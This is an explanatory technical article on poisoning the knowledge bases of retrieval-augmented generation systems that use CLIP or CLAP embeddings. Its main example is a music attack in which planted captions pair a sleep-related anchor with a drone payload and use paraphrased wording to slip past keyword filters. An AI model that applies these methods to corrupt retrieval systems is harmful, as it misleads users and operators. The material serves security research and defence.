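# Adversarial attacks on shared embedding spaces used for retrieval in multimodal generation

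## How does a generation system retrieve through a shared embedding space?

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a database and gives the results to a generative model along with the user's request. Developers first used this method with language models, to reduce invented answers and supply facts newer than the training data. It has since spread to systems that generate music, sound effects and pictures, or answer questions about photographs. In these systems, the database, or knowledge base, holds captions, recordings, images, or pairs of these.

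The user of a generation system types words, but the useful material may be a sound or an image, so the system compares them in a shared embedding space. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Two encoders trained together can place texts and sounds, or texts and images, in a single space where matching items lie close together. The system turns the request into a point in that space and retrieves the entries nearest to it.

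An attacker can manipulate this system without changing the request, the encoders or the generator. Anyone who can add entries to the knowledge base can write a caption, or alter an image or a recording, so that it lands near ordinary requests in the shared embedding space and the system passes it to the generator. The direct evidence for music comes from *Mental Damage* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which planted captions steered a text-to-music system. Most other work concerns images.

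### From a request to a ranked list

An embedding usually has several hundred entries. The audio-text encoders of Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation*, produce 512 numbers for every sentence and every recording, and other models of the same family produce 768 or 1,024. What counts for retrieval is the direction in which the list points, and the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

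$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here *u · v* is the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists) and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The cosine runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Most systems scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the cosine equal to the dot product. The squared straight-line distance between two embeddings is then 2 − 2cos(*u*,*v*), so ranking by highest cosine gives the same order as ranking by shortest distance.

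An encoder embeds every entry in the knowledge base in advance, and the system stores the embeddings. When a request arrives, the text encoder embeds it, and the system computes the cosine similarity between that embedding and each stored one. The system then passes the *k* entries with the highest scores to the next component, which receives the entries themselves (the words of a caption, or the recording). This is called top-*k* retrieval, and *k* is usually between 3 and 10 in the systems below.

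Two features of this procedure matter for any attack. First, plain top-*k* retrieval has no minimum score, so it returns *k* entries even when none of them fits. An entry is retrieved if it scores higher than the *k*-th best competitor, however poor that competitor is. Second, the score depends only on the embeddings, so an entry's origin, age and accuracy don't affect its rank. Some entries, known as hubs, lie close to many unrelated requests and are retrieved for all of them.

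### How contrastive training arranges the space

Contrastive training creates the shared embedding space by adjusting two encoders on pairs of matching items until each item lies closer to its own partner than to the partners of others. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, does this for images and text. The CLAP family of models does it for audio and text.

Training proceeds in batches. From *N* pairs the encoders produce *N* embeddings for each medium, which gives *N* × *N* possible combinations, of which *N* are true pairs and the rest are mismatches. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is low when the true pairs have clearly higher cosines than the mismatches. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write CLIP's loss as the average of two terms, one for each direction of matching:

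$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{x\to y}+\mathcal{L}_{y\to x}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{x\to y}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{y\to x}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_j\cdot y_i/\tau)}$$

In these formulas, *x*ᵢ is the embedding of the *i*-th image (or recording) and *y*ᵢ is the embedding of its accompanying text. Both are scaled to length 1, so each dot product is a cosine. The index *j* runs over all candidates in the batch, including the true partner. The logarithm is natural, and exp is the exponential function. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner among the *N* candidates. The positive temperature τ sets how strongly differences between cosines affect that probability, and training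 usually adjusts τ along with the encoders.

For example, a recording in a batch of three might have a cosine of 0.5 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two wrong ones. Dividing these by a temperature of 0.1 gives 5, 2 and 1, whose exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7. These add up to 158.5, so the model gives the true caption a probability of 148.4 divided by 158.5, or about 0.94. The recording adds the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.07, to the summed loss. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between cosines. With the same three cosines, the probability would be 0.41 at a temperature of 1 and indistinguishable from 1 at 0.01, the value at which CLIP's training ended.

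Subtracting 0.3 from all three cosines doesn't change the result, so a true pair at 0.2 with rivals at −0.1 and −0.2 also gets 0.94. The loss depends on the margins between candidates, not on how high the cosines are. Correct matches can therefore have quite low cosines, as they do in practice.

The pairs come largely from the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from publicly available internet sources. Its builders searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 terms, took at most 20,000 pairs per term, and trained in batches of 32,768. Less audio data is available. Wu and colleagues gathered 633,526 audio-text pairs, about 4,325 hours of sound, from eight public sources. They then added smaller captioned collections and AudioSet, which has 1.9 million samples with labels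 but no captions, for a total of about 2.5 million samples. They captioned the AudioSet clips by putting the labels into a template that begins "The sound of" or by having a language model write a sentence from them.

The CLAP recipe has stayed much the same since. *Text-Prompted CLAP* (2026) still describes the two-way loss as standard, and stresses that the model encodes audio and text independently, so a recording has the same embedding whatever the request. Fast search depends on this, because the system can embed the whole knowledge base once and reuse the embeddings. It also means that finding where an entry will lie doesn't require knowing the exact wording of a future request.

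The encoders learn which text tends to accompany which image or sound. The loss does not measure whether the text is true. Web captions include comments and loosely related remarks as well as plain descriptions, and a template sentence made from AudioSet labels repeats any errors in the labels. The loss also does not measure what a recording is for. A slow, low drone from a horror film soundtrack can be close to a request for sleep music in the space, because the same words describe the sound in both cases. Closeness is evidence of co-occurrence, which is often a good guide to meaning but does not guarantee truth, origin or fitness for a purpose.

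Retrieval through a shared embedding space is imperfect even on clean data. In one configuration of Wu and colleagues' model, the clip paired with a caption ranked first in 36.7% of searches on AudioCaps, a collection of ten-second clips with human-written captions, and in the top ten in 83.2%. A system that retrieves several entries will therefore often pass its generator some that fit only loosely, so odd entries among the results are not necessarily a sign of tampering.

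### The modality gap

A sentence and the sound it describes end up some distance apart in a shared embedding space. Liang and colleagues found that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of a sphere of radius 1, with a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two groups. They found similar separation in models of video, medical images and amino-acid sequences, and named it the modality gap.

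In *Leveraging Audio-Only Data for Text-Queried Target Sound Extraction*, Saijo, Ebbers and colleagues (2024) used two CLAP models, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Microsoft, to measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of AudioCaps recordings and their captions. The average was only around 0.4, even though the training data for both models included AudioCaps.

Scores between items in the same medium fall on a different scale from scores across media. When Liang and colleagues compared 5,000 captions with one another in CLIP's text encoder, the average cosine was 0.51, and for images in CLIP's image encoder it was 0.47, even though most of the pairs were unrelated. CLIP's figures do not apply exactly to CLAP, but the pattern is probably similar, so a cosine of 0.4 between a text and a sound may indicate a far better match than 0.5 between two texts. A search that ranked captions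 and recordings in one list would tend to put captions first for a typed request, whatever they described.

Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the start of training. An untrained encoder squeezes its outputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random starting values produce different cones. The contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) disputes this with a theorem that neither the width of the cones nor the temperature affects the gap that remains once training converges. It instead attributes the gap to dimension collapse, in which the embeddings stop using some of the available directions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) attributes the gap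 to the loss itself, because training with independent encoders can lower the loss's denominator by pushing the embeddings of the two media apart as groups. Saijo and colleagues suggest a simpler factor that may also contribute, which is that a recording holds more than its caption mentions, so its embedding has content with no counterpart in the text.

The gap also involves more than an offset between the two sets of embeddings. In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the offset between the average text and audio embeddings in CLAP brings only limited improvement. In their analysis, most of the similarity score comes from a small set of directions along which text and audio vary together. The strength of this shared variation falls almost to zero within the first hundred of many hundreds of directions, and what remains is largely specific to one medium.

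The harm done by the gap depends on the use. Saijo and colleagues trained a model to extract one sound from a mixture, using audio embeddings to describe the target, then tested it with text embeddings. On AudioCaps, the quality of the extracted sound was 5.1 decibels, compared with 7.6 for a model trained on text throughout. Randomly blanking out parts of the embeddings during training raised the audio-trained model's result to 8.1. Ranking suffers much less, because all candidates of one medium lie on the same side of the gap. *SLAP* (2025) presents a way to train music encoders without mismatched pairs and reports a smaller gap than CLAP's. It also states that cosine search works even when text and audio occupy disjoint regions.

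### What four kinds of system compare

The systems that retrieve for generation differ in what they hold against what, and in what they then hand to the generator.

| Kind of system | Query | Compared with | What the generator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music from enriched prompts | The user's text | Captions | Retrieved captions, or a prompt rewritten with their help |
| Audio diffusion with retrieval | The user's text, or a description of missing sounds | Captions or recordings, depending on the system | Features of the recordings, in some systems with their captions |
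| Image generation with retrieval | The user's text | Images | Features of the images, in some systems with their captions |
| Question answering about pictures | An image, a question, or both | Stored images, texts or pairs | The retrieved pairs, beside the question |

People ask for music by mood or occasion ("something calm for studying"), but music generators respond better to descriptions of tempo, instruments and texture. Retrieval can add these details to a prompt from the captions of existing music. Wen and colleagues trace the approach to Gonzales and Rudzicz, who in 2024 extended prompts with musical terms from similar entries in MusicCaps, a set of 5,521 music clips with written captions.

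*Enhancing Text-to-Music Generation Through Retrieval-Augmented Prompt Rewrite* (Ding, McFee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that used CLAP to find the MusicCaps captions most similar to a novice's prompt, by text or by sound. Participants picked the relevant terms, GPT-3.5 turned them into a short expert description, and Stable Audio 2.0 generated the music. Listeners rated the results significantly higher than music generated from the novice prompts, and on the whole the method did better than a language model fine-tuned to rewrite prompts without retrieval. Because participants chose the terms before the music was generated, they could have ignored a caption that looked out of place.

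The system that Wen and colleagues built for their experiments works without such a person. CLAP's text encoder embeds the request and every caption in MusicCaps, the system retrieves the five captions with the highest cosine similarity to the request, and MusicGen, Meta's music generator, produces a clip from the request and those captions. Retrieval compares text only with text, although CLAP was trained to match text with sound.

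Here the system compares a request with captions, but every term in the contrastive loss above compares a text with a recording or an image. Training brings two captions close together in CLAP only indirectly, by drawing both towards similar sounds. This helps with music, where very different phrases can describe the same sound. But it favours captions that describe similar acoustics over captions that share an intention, and a request for study music mostly expresses an intention. The modality gap doesn't affect the ranking, because the request and the captions lie on the same side of it.

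A system can enrich a prompt without a search. *Text-to-music Generation via Structured Captions AND Interpretable Evaluation* (2026) reports that ACE-Step 1.5 expands a short request into a detailed plan with metadata, lyrics and long captions, and that Qwen-Music rewrites free-form prompts into musical tags and lyrics. A language model can do this from its training alone, so planted captions threaten only systems that look captions up.

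**Recordings that condition an audio generator.** In this approach, the retrieved material goes into the generator itself. *Retrieval-Augmented Text-to-Audio Generation* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach with Re-AudioLDM, a system built to help with rare sounds. In the paper's example, an ordinary model was asked for a man who talks, pops a champagne cork and laughs, but it produced only the talking.

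Re-AudioLDM embeds the request with CLAP and retrieves the nearest entries in AudioCaps, each of which is a recording with its caption. AudioMAE then extracts features from the recordings, and T5, a language model, extracts features from the captions. The generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step it uses the retrieved features through cross-attention, a mechanism that weights parts of one input by their relevance to another. A decoder and a vocoder turn the result into a waveform. CLAP selects the entries, but the generator uses the features that AudioMAE and T5 extract from them, so an entry that CLAP ranks highly does not necessarily have much effect on the output.

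The retrieved pairs had a large effect on the results Yuan and colleagues report. The Fréchet audio distance, which is lower when generated clips as a group resemble real ones, fell from 2.31 without retrieval to 1.95 with three retrieved recordings, and to 1.48 when the captions of those recordings were also supplied. The CLAP score, the cosine similarity between the request and the generated sound expressed as a percentage, rose from 26.75 to 31.05 and then to 37.07. Adding the captions accounted for more than half of the improvement on each measure. The CLAP score calls for some caution because the same type of encoder was used to retrieve the material and to score the result.

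*Audiobox TTA-RAG* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) retrieves recordings without captions, which are not always available. At inference, the system compares the text of the request directly with the embeddings of over 1.8 million unlabelled AudioSet recordings. Yang and colleagues class Re-AudioLDM's search as text with text, so music prompting is not the only case in which captions alone decide the ranking. During training, their own system compared sound with sound, retrieving the recordings closest to each training clip. On 5,546 requests for kinds of sound that the training data lacked, three retrieved clips raised the CLAP score from 20.40 to 27.71. When the system searched by text during training as well as at inference, the score reached only 21.19.

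Yang and colleagues explain that a search by sound returns clips that resemble the target, so the generator learns to use them. Presumably it also learns to rely on them. On AudioCaps, whose sounds the model knew from training, retrieval from AudioSet raised the CLAP score from 34.21 to 37.73 but worsened the Fréchet audio distance from 2.54 to 4.73. They attribute this to the output moving towards the retrieved recordings and away from the reference. The system is meant to do this for rare requests, but the output would move towards a planted recording in the same way.

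Both of these systems need a generator trained for retrieval from the beginning. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AudioRAG+*, add retrieval to finished generators. The generator first produces a clip from the request alone. A language model that accepts audio, which Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for this task, listens to the clip and lists the sounds that are missing or poor. CLAP then compares that list, as text, with unlabelled recordings from AudioSet and Freesound, a site for user-uploaded sounds. The generator runs again with the best match. Inside it, a new attention layer for the retrieved audio works beside the old one for text:

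$$z_{\text{new}}=z_t+\lambda z_a$$

where *z*ₜ is the output of the text layer, *z*ₐ that of the audio layer, and λ a weight that sets how much the retrieved recording counts. The gain depends on the generator. On a test of requests unlike the training data, the CLAP score of AudioLDM2 rose from 29.0 to 34.2, but that of the stronger TangoFlux only from 43.3 to 43.7. The query in this design is text that a model wrote in response to a flawed first attempt, so an attacker who wanted to place a recording near it would have to guess at the generator's weaknesses as well as at users' requests.

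Audio researchers borrowed retrieval from image generation, where retrieved images condition the generator. Yuan and colleagues credit Blattmann and colleagues with selecting related images by nearest-neighbour search. They credit KNN-Diffusion with using image features from large databases during generation, which lets a generator work in a visual domain new to it. Chen and colleagues then extended retrieval from images alone to image-text pairs. A more recent example is *ImageRAG* (2025), which Zhao and colleagues cite for generation guided by reference images.

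When a generation system uses CLIP for the search, it embeds the user's text, compares it with the embeddings of stored images, and passes features of the nearest images to the generator, usually a diffusion model. The comparison crosses the modality gap, as in Yang and colleagues' audio system. An image's caption, if it has one, may not affect whether the system retrieves it. In that case, someone who wants the image retrieved must alter its pixels.

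A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. With retrieval, it receives the user's picture and question along with image-text pairs from a knowledge base, such as a photograph of a building with a paragraph on its history. The designer can have the system compare the user's picture with stored pictures, the question with stored texts or pictures, or some combination of picture and question with whole pairs. This choice determines which part of a pair affects retrieval. If the search compares only pictures, it selects a pair by its picture and ignores the text, even though the model is most likely to take its answer from the text.

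## What can an attacker change, and how is success measured?

An attacker can interfere with this kind of retrieval through the encoders' training data, the knowledge base, or the user's query. Tampering with training data distorts the embedding space itself, but the attacker must act before someone trains the encoder, or persuade an operator to adopt a tampered copy of it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, consider this difficult when a large company has released the encoder. To tamper with the query, the attacker must get between the user and the system. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list one attack that appends words to a question and another that alters the picture a user submits. Such an attack normally affects only that request.

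A planted entry stays in the knowledge base until someone removes it, and it can affect every user whose request lands near it in the embedding space. Planting it may take no special access, because operators often fill knowledge bases from sites where anyone can post. Wen and colleagues describe an operator who collects music and captions from public sources, so the attacker only has to upload some. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, call the database "a particularly exposed attack surface". Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 plant material before retrieval and only 5 interfere with the retrieval step. Most of the others extract private data.

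These counts measure what researchers study, which may differ from what happens to working systems. *ToxicRAG* (2026) assumes that the attacker can write to the database but does not establish whether any particular deployment allows it. Wen and colleagues added their captions directly to MusicCaps, so their experiment does not test whether planted captions would remain after an operator collected and cleaned the data.

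### What the attacker knows and can write

An attacker with white-box access has the encoder's parameters and can calculate how each small change to an entry moves its embedding. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters, but papers differ on what the attacker can query. In Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), *RAG Security and Privacy*, black-box attackers can send requests and observe the outputs. Zou and colleagues' black-box attacker cannot query the retriever. One black-box attack in Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, makes up to 100,000 calls to the target's encoder.

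White-box access to the encoder is a fairly realistic assumption, because many systems use encoders that anyone can download. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, point to one public text encoder with more than 300 million downloads. An attacker who doesn't know which encoder a system uses can develop the attack on a similar one, though it may not transfer. Access to the generator is a more demanding assumption, and most of these attacks don't need it. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) study question answering with images and text in *MM-PoisonRAG*, and only one of their four settings requires generator access.

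What the attacker can write determines how much control the attacker has over an entry's embedding.

| What the attacker writes | Control over the embedding | What the attack requires of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Captions (Wen and colleagues) | Through the choice of words | It searches captions and takes them from an open source |
| Images or recordings (Zhang and colleagues) | Through small changes to pixels or waveform | It accepts uploaded files and embeds them |
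| Image-text pairs (Ha and colleagues) | Through the picture, the text, or both | It takes in both halves of the pair together |
| Raw vectors (Li and colleagues) | Complete | It accepts embeddings that someone else computed |

Usually the operator's own encoder computes the embeddings, so an attacker has to find a text or file whose embedding lands where they want it. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who can supply the vectors directly. Platforms such as Hugging Face host datasets with precomputed embeddings, and users often index them on the assumption that each vector represents its text. An attacker can upload a modified version of such a dataset without any access to the systems that will use it. The paper's other routes require more of the attacker, who exports all or some of the target's embeddings in two of them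 and encodes public questions with the same encoder as the target in a third. The attack also needs many entries. At the rate of about 1% used for the paper's headline figures, an attacker would have to plant about 10,000 vectors in a database of a million. By comparison, Wen and colleagues planted five captions per request in MusicCaps.

Some attacks rely on demanding assumptions that the white-box and black-box labels don't show. *Confundo* (2026) criticises most text attacks for assuming that the user will type exactly the wording the attacker prepared for. It also notes that systems split long documents into chunks before embedding them, which can separate the part written to match the query from the part written to mislead. Splitting matters less for music captions, which are short enough to stay whole.

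### Two conditions that pull against each other

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a planted text to work against a system that answers questions from documents. Let *Q* be the question, *R* the false answer that the attacker wants, *P* the planted text, and *D*′ the database after the attack. The conditions are:

$$P\in\text{Top-}k(Q;D')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{LLM}(Q;P)=R$$

The retrieval condition, on the left, requires *P* to be among the *k* entries the system retrieves for *Q*. The generation condition, on the right, requires the language model to answer *R* when it receives *P* alone as context.

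Zou and colleagues built each planted text from two pieces, one to keep it close to the question and one to supply the false answer. In their black-box version, the first piece is the question itself, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", and the second is a false passage announcing that Tim Cook has taken the job. They combined the two because the question is the closest text to itself but contains no answer, and each word added to tell the false story can move the text away from the question.

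In a test on Natural Questions, a set of questions with a database of 2.7 million texts, the attacker planted five texts per question and the system retrieved five. When the planted texts were copies of the question, the system retrieved all of them but gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. When they were false passages alone, it retrieved 48% of them and gave the attacker's answer to 69% of questions. When each text combined the question with a false passage, the figures were 96% and 97%. However, a text that misleads the system isn't always harder to retrieve. On HotpotQA, another question set, the system retrieved 99% of the false passages alone and was misled every time, presumably because the passages already resembled the questions closely enough.

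Wen and colleagues describe the same compromise for music captions as a sum to maximise:

$$\max_{c}\;\mathcal{R}(c;q)+\lambda\,\mathcal{S}(c;t)$$

*c* is the caption, *q* is the request and *t* is the kind of music the attacker wants. 𝓡 measures how plausibly the caption matches the request, 𝓢 measures how strongly it steers the output towards *t*, and λ sets the weight of steering relative to retrieval. The same caption text has to both match the request and steer the output.

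The tension eases when one part of an entry gets it retrieved and another influences the output. If a system compares requests only with pictures, an attacker can alter the picture to get the entry retrieved and write the accompanying text freely. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) applies Zou and colleagues' conditions to such image-text pairs. An attacker who writes raw vectors has the most freedom, because they can pair any vector with any content.

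An attack that meets both conditions can still fail, because the generation condition considers the planted text alone and a real system also supplies other entries. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts with the correct answer. In Zou and colleagues' default test, the five planted texts could fill all five places in the results.

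### One request, one subject or every request

How much an attacker must know about requests depends on which ones the attack targets. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three cases. In the first, the attacker knows the exact requests, such as "calm music for studying". In the second, the attacker knows only the subject, such as study music, and tries to reach any request about it using a small sample of examples. In the third, the attacker targets all requests, using a sample that covers only part of their variety.

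Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the middle case the most realistic, since someone promoting a message can't control how users phrase a search but usually wants to reach people with a particular interest. In text search, they found the first case easy, but reaching all queries took a relatively large number of planted passages. Zhang and colleagues make a similar division for images, defining a subject either by a keyword or by a cluster of queries with nearby embeddings.

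An attacker can also target a single fact without knowing how users will ask about it. In *MIRAGE* (2025), the attacker doesn't know the users' questions or topics, so they use invented questions to write one document and plant it. The attack is then tested on real questions.

Attackers also differ in whether they want a particular output or merely a bad one. Ha and colleagues' local attack steers the system towards answering "white" to a question about the colour of a dress, while their global attack makes it reply "sorry" to everything. In a music system, a targeted attack might produce a menacing drone when a user asks for sleep music, and an untargeted one might produce unusable noise for every request. Untargeted attacks can be technically easier because the planted image or recording doesn't have to look or sound like anything in particular, but users and operators are more likely to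 notice them.

### Measuring retrieval

The simplest measure for a single planted entry is the share of requests whose top *k* results contain it. Zhang and colleagues obtain it from Recall@*k*, a standard measure of search quality:

$$R@k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{R_i^{k}}{R_i}\times 100\%$$

*M* is the number of requests, *R*ᵢ is the number of relevant items for request *i*, and *R*ᵢᵏ is the number of those items in the top *k*. Attacks are scored with the planted entry as the only relevant item, so each fraction *R*ᵢᵏ/*R*ᵢ is either 0 or 1.

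With several planted entries per request, Wen and colleagues and Zou and colleagues use precision, recall and F1. If an attacker plants *N* entries and *a* of them reach the top *k*, then:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{a}{k},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{a}{N},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The choice of *k* and *N* limits these scores, as Wen and colleagues' results with five planted captions show. The maximum possible value is in brackets.

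| *k* | Planted captions retrieved, on average | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.94 | 0.980 (1) | 0.588 (0.6) | 0.735 (0.75) |
| 5 | 4.54 | 0.908 (1) | 0.908 (1) | 0.908 (1) |
| 10 | 4.72 | 0.472 (0.5) | 0.944 (1) | 0.629 (0.667) |

F1 is lower at *k* = 10 than at *k* = 5, even though the system retrieves slightly more of the planted captions, because five captions can't fill ten places. An average recall of 0.5 could mean that half the planted captions appeared for every request, or that all of them appeared for half the requests. Ben-Tov and Sharif avoid this ambiguity with appeared@*k*, the share of requests for which at least one planted entry reaches the top *k*.

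Median rank doesn't depend on *k*. For each request, the tester ranks the whole database and notes the planted entry's position, then takes the median over all requests. A median rank of 1 means the entry came first for at least half of the requests. But an entry that came first for 40% of requests and thousandth for the rest would have a median rank of 1,000, even though it reached the generator each time it came first.

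An attacker who targets one subject usually wants the planted entry to stay out of the results for other subjects. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the same measures on unrelated queries, where low retrieval means a stealthier attack. They also measure how often genuine items still reach the top *k*. A single planted entry takes only one place, so it can push the best match out of first position while barely changing the number of genuine items in the top ten.

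### From retrieval to harm

End-to-end success is the share of requests for which the planted entry reaches the generator and changes the output as the attacker intended. It is the product of two rates:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{steered}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

Suppose an attacker targets 100 requests. The system retrieves the planted entry for 80 of them, and the entry steers the output in 60% of those 80 cases, so the attack succeeds for 48 requests. If the attacker rewrites the entry to resemble the requests more closely, retrieval might rise to 95% while steering falls to 40% of retrieved cases. End-to-end success would then drop from 48% to 38%, despite the higher retrieval rate.

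For questions with short factual answers, Zou and colleagues report an attack success rate, the share of questions for which the output contains the attacker's answer. Checking by hand gave rates within eight percentage points of this string matching for every model. But string matching also counts a response that mentions the attacker's answer to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, therefore separate mention from endorsement. They also compare responses to the same question from clean and poisoned databases, because a system can give the attacker's answer without any attack. If 5 of the 48 successes above would have occurred with the clean database too, the attack changed only 43 outputs.

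For music, Wen and colleagues report the average cosine similarity in CLAP between the generated clips and the attacker's target category, with and without the planted captions. This shows how far the output moved on average. Without a threshold for what counts as the wrong music, it can't show how many requests went wrong, so it can't be compared with the 48% in the example.

A generator may give a retrieved entry little weight, find better evidence in the other entries, or rely on what it learned in training. In one of Ha and colleagues' tests on the WebQA question set, the system retrieved the planted pair for 99.8% of questions but gave the attacker's answer to only 23.0%. It answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly before the attack and 16.0% after it. On another set, MultimodalQA, the system retrieved the planted pair for fewer questions (88.8%) but gave the attacker's answer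 to more of them (56.8%). The generator received two pairs per question on WebQA and only one on MultimodalQA, which may account for part of the difference.

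## How do poisoned captions redirect a text-to-music system?

Music for falling asleep and music for a horror film serve opposite purposes but can sound much alike. Both may be slow, with long low notes, little movement in pitch and heavy reverberation, so their captions can share much of the same vocabulary. Wen and colleagues built the attack in *Mental Damage* on the overlap between these two kinds of music.

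Wen and colleagues divide music descriptions into two levels. High-level language covers purpose and mood, as in "calm music for studying". Low-level language covers the sound, including tempo, instruments, texture, loudness and timbre (the character of a tone). They argue that low-level descriptions steer a generator more reliably because these recur throughout caption collections, while any single purpose is rare. "Slow, soft piano" also leaves the generator fewer choices than "music for studying", which could mean many genres and instruments.

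The database in their experiment is MusicCaps, which Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues created to test a music generator at Google and describe in *MusicLM* (2023). Ten professional musicians wrote its captions, which average four sentences and describe ten-second clips. The captions separate sound from purpose less neatly than the argument suggests. Three of the five examples in *MusicLM* name a place where the song might play, such as a bar or a festival, but only in the last sentence, after several about the sound. So when a user asks for music to sleep to, probably few captions would match the request as closely as one that opens with that purpose.

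### Anchor, target and payload

Each planted caption has two parts. The anchor repeats the purpose of the user's request so that the system retrieves the caption. The payload describes the sound that the attacker wants and steers the generator. Wen and colleagues write the whole caption as:

$$c_p=c_{\text{anchor}}(q)\,\|\,c_{\text{payload}}(t)$$

Here *q* is the request, *t* is the kind of music the attacker wants, and ‖ means one text follows the other. Zou and colleagues joined two pieces of text in a similar way to meet their retrieval and generation conditions, but their second piece stated a false fact, which a music payload doesn't do.

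The anchor is the easy part to write. If a user asks for calm music to study to, the anchor might be "calm study music" or "relaxing background music".

The attacker then has to choose a target, and some targets are too different from the request to work well. If someone asks for calm study music, rock has the wrong purpose, but it is also fast, loud and dense. A caption that promised calm study music and then described rock would drift away from the request in the embedding space, and it would give the generator contradictory instructions. Spooky music also has the wrong purpose, but it can be as slow and sparse as study music. Wen and colleagues express this preference as a formula:

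$$t^*=\arg\max_{t\in\mathcal{T}}\Big(\text{Oppose}_{\text{func}}(s,t)-\text{Conflict}_{\text{desc}}(s,t)\Big)$$

Here *s* is the kind of music the user wants and 𝒯 is the set of possible targets. The first term measures how strongly the purposes of *s* and a possible target *t* oppose each other, and the second measures how much their descriptions of sound conflict. The chosen target *t*\* has the highest score when the second term is subtracted from the first. With invented scores, rock might get 0.7 for opposition and 0.8 for conflict, a difference of −0.1, while spooky music might get 0.8 and 0.2, a difference of 0.6.

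Wen and colleagues don't explain how to calculate either score. In their experiment, Anthropic's language model Sonnet 4.6 proposed the targets. In an anonymous earlier version, they multiplied the conflict term by a weight β, which would let the attacker decide how much a clash of sound matters. They dropped β in the later version but reported the same results, so the formula is best read as a description of what makes a good target.

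The attacker writes the payload by translating the target into descriptions of sound. Instead of the word "spooky", the caption might mention "distant echoing chimes" or a "hollow reverberant space". For the study request, one of the paper's diagrams shows a horror style as the target and a payload of sparse piano and hollow drones. Wen and colleagues expect such phrases to steer the generator better than a label would and to blend more easily with the anchor. A filter for words such as "horror" would also miss them.

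The attacker doesn't see the database, encoder or generator, and doesn't compute any embeddings. The attacker can upload any plausible recording with each caption, because the search doesn't use the recording.

### From a request for sleep music to a drone

In the paper's worked example, the user asks for "something very slow and simple that helps my mind shut down before sleep". The attack's target is ritualistic dark drone ambient, which, like sleep music, has continuous low tones, an extremely slow tempo and minimal pitch movement.

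The five planted captions are 22 to 26 words long. The first describes something very slow and simple, with "steady tones for sleep", and then long low notes and slightly detuned layers that beat against each other. (Beating is the slow throb between two notes that are almost in tune.) Two others contain the word "sleep", and another echoes the user's phrase about shutting down. The remaining caption has no anchor and describes a dense cluster of low notes with a persistent rumble and a gradual build-up of harmonic weight.

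Most of the planted captions share the request's purpose and several of its words, which may be enough for CLAP to match them to the request. A test in *Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) suggests why. Cheng and Lerch swapped one property between the two instruments in a caption, so that a distorted guitar and a clean piano became a clean guitar and a distorted piano. In four music-text models, including a version of Microsoft's CLAP, the swap moved the caption's embedding by a median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of only 0.007 to 0.030. Replacing words with synonyms, which preserved the meaning, moved it further, by 0.062 to 0.122.

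The embeddings in that test depended much more on which words a caption contained than on how the words fitted together. This presumably makes an anchor more effective, because "slow", "simple" and "sleep" pull a caption towards the request even when the rest of it describes something the user wouldn't want.

Four of the five captions also mention what the music lacks, such as rhythm or percussion. These phrases probably contribute little to retrieval. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) reports that negating part of a description moved its CLAP embedding only 30% as far as changing the content did, so "no percussion" may have an embedding close to that of "percussion".

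The system then sends the request and the retrieved captions to MusicGen. Copet, Kreuk and colleagues trained this model on 20,000 hours of licensed music and describe it in *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023). MusicGen encodes text with T5, not CLAP. It generates audio codes in 50 steps per second of audio, using cross-attention to draw on the encoded text at every step. A decoder then turns the codes into sound.

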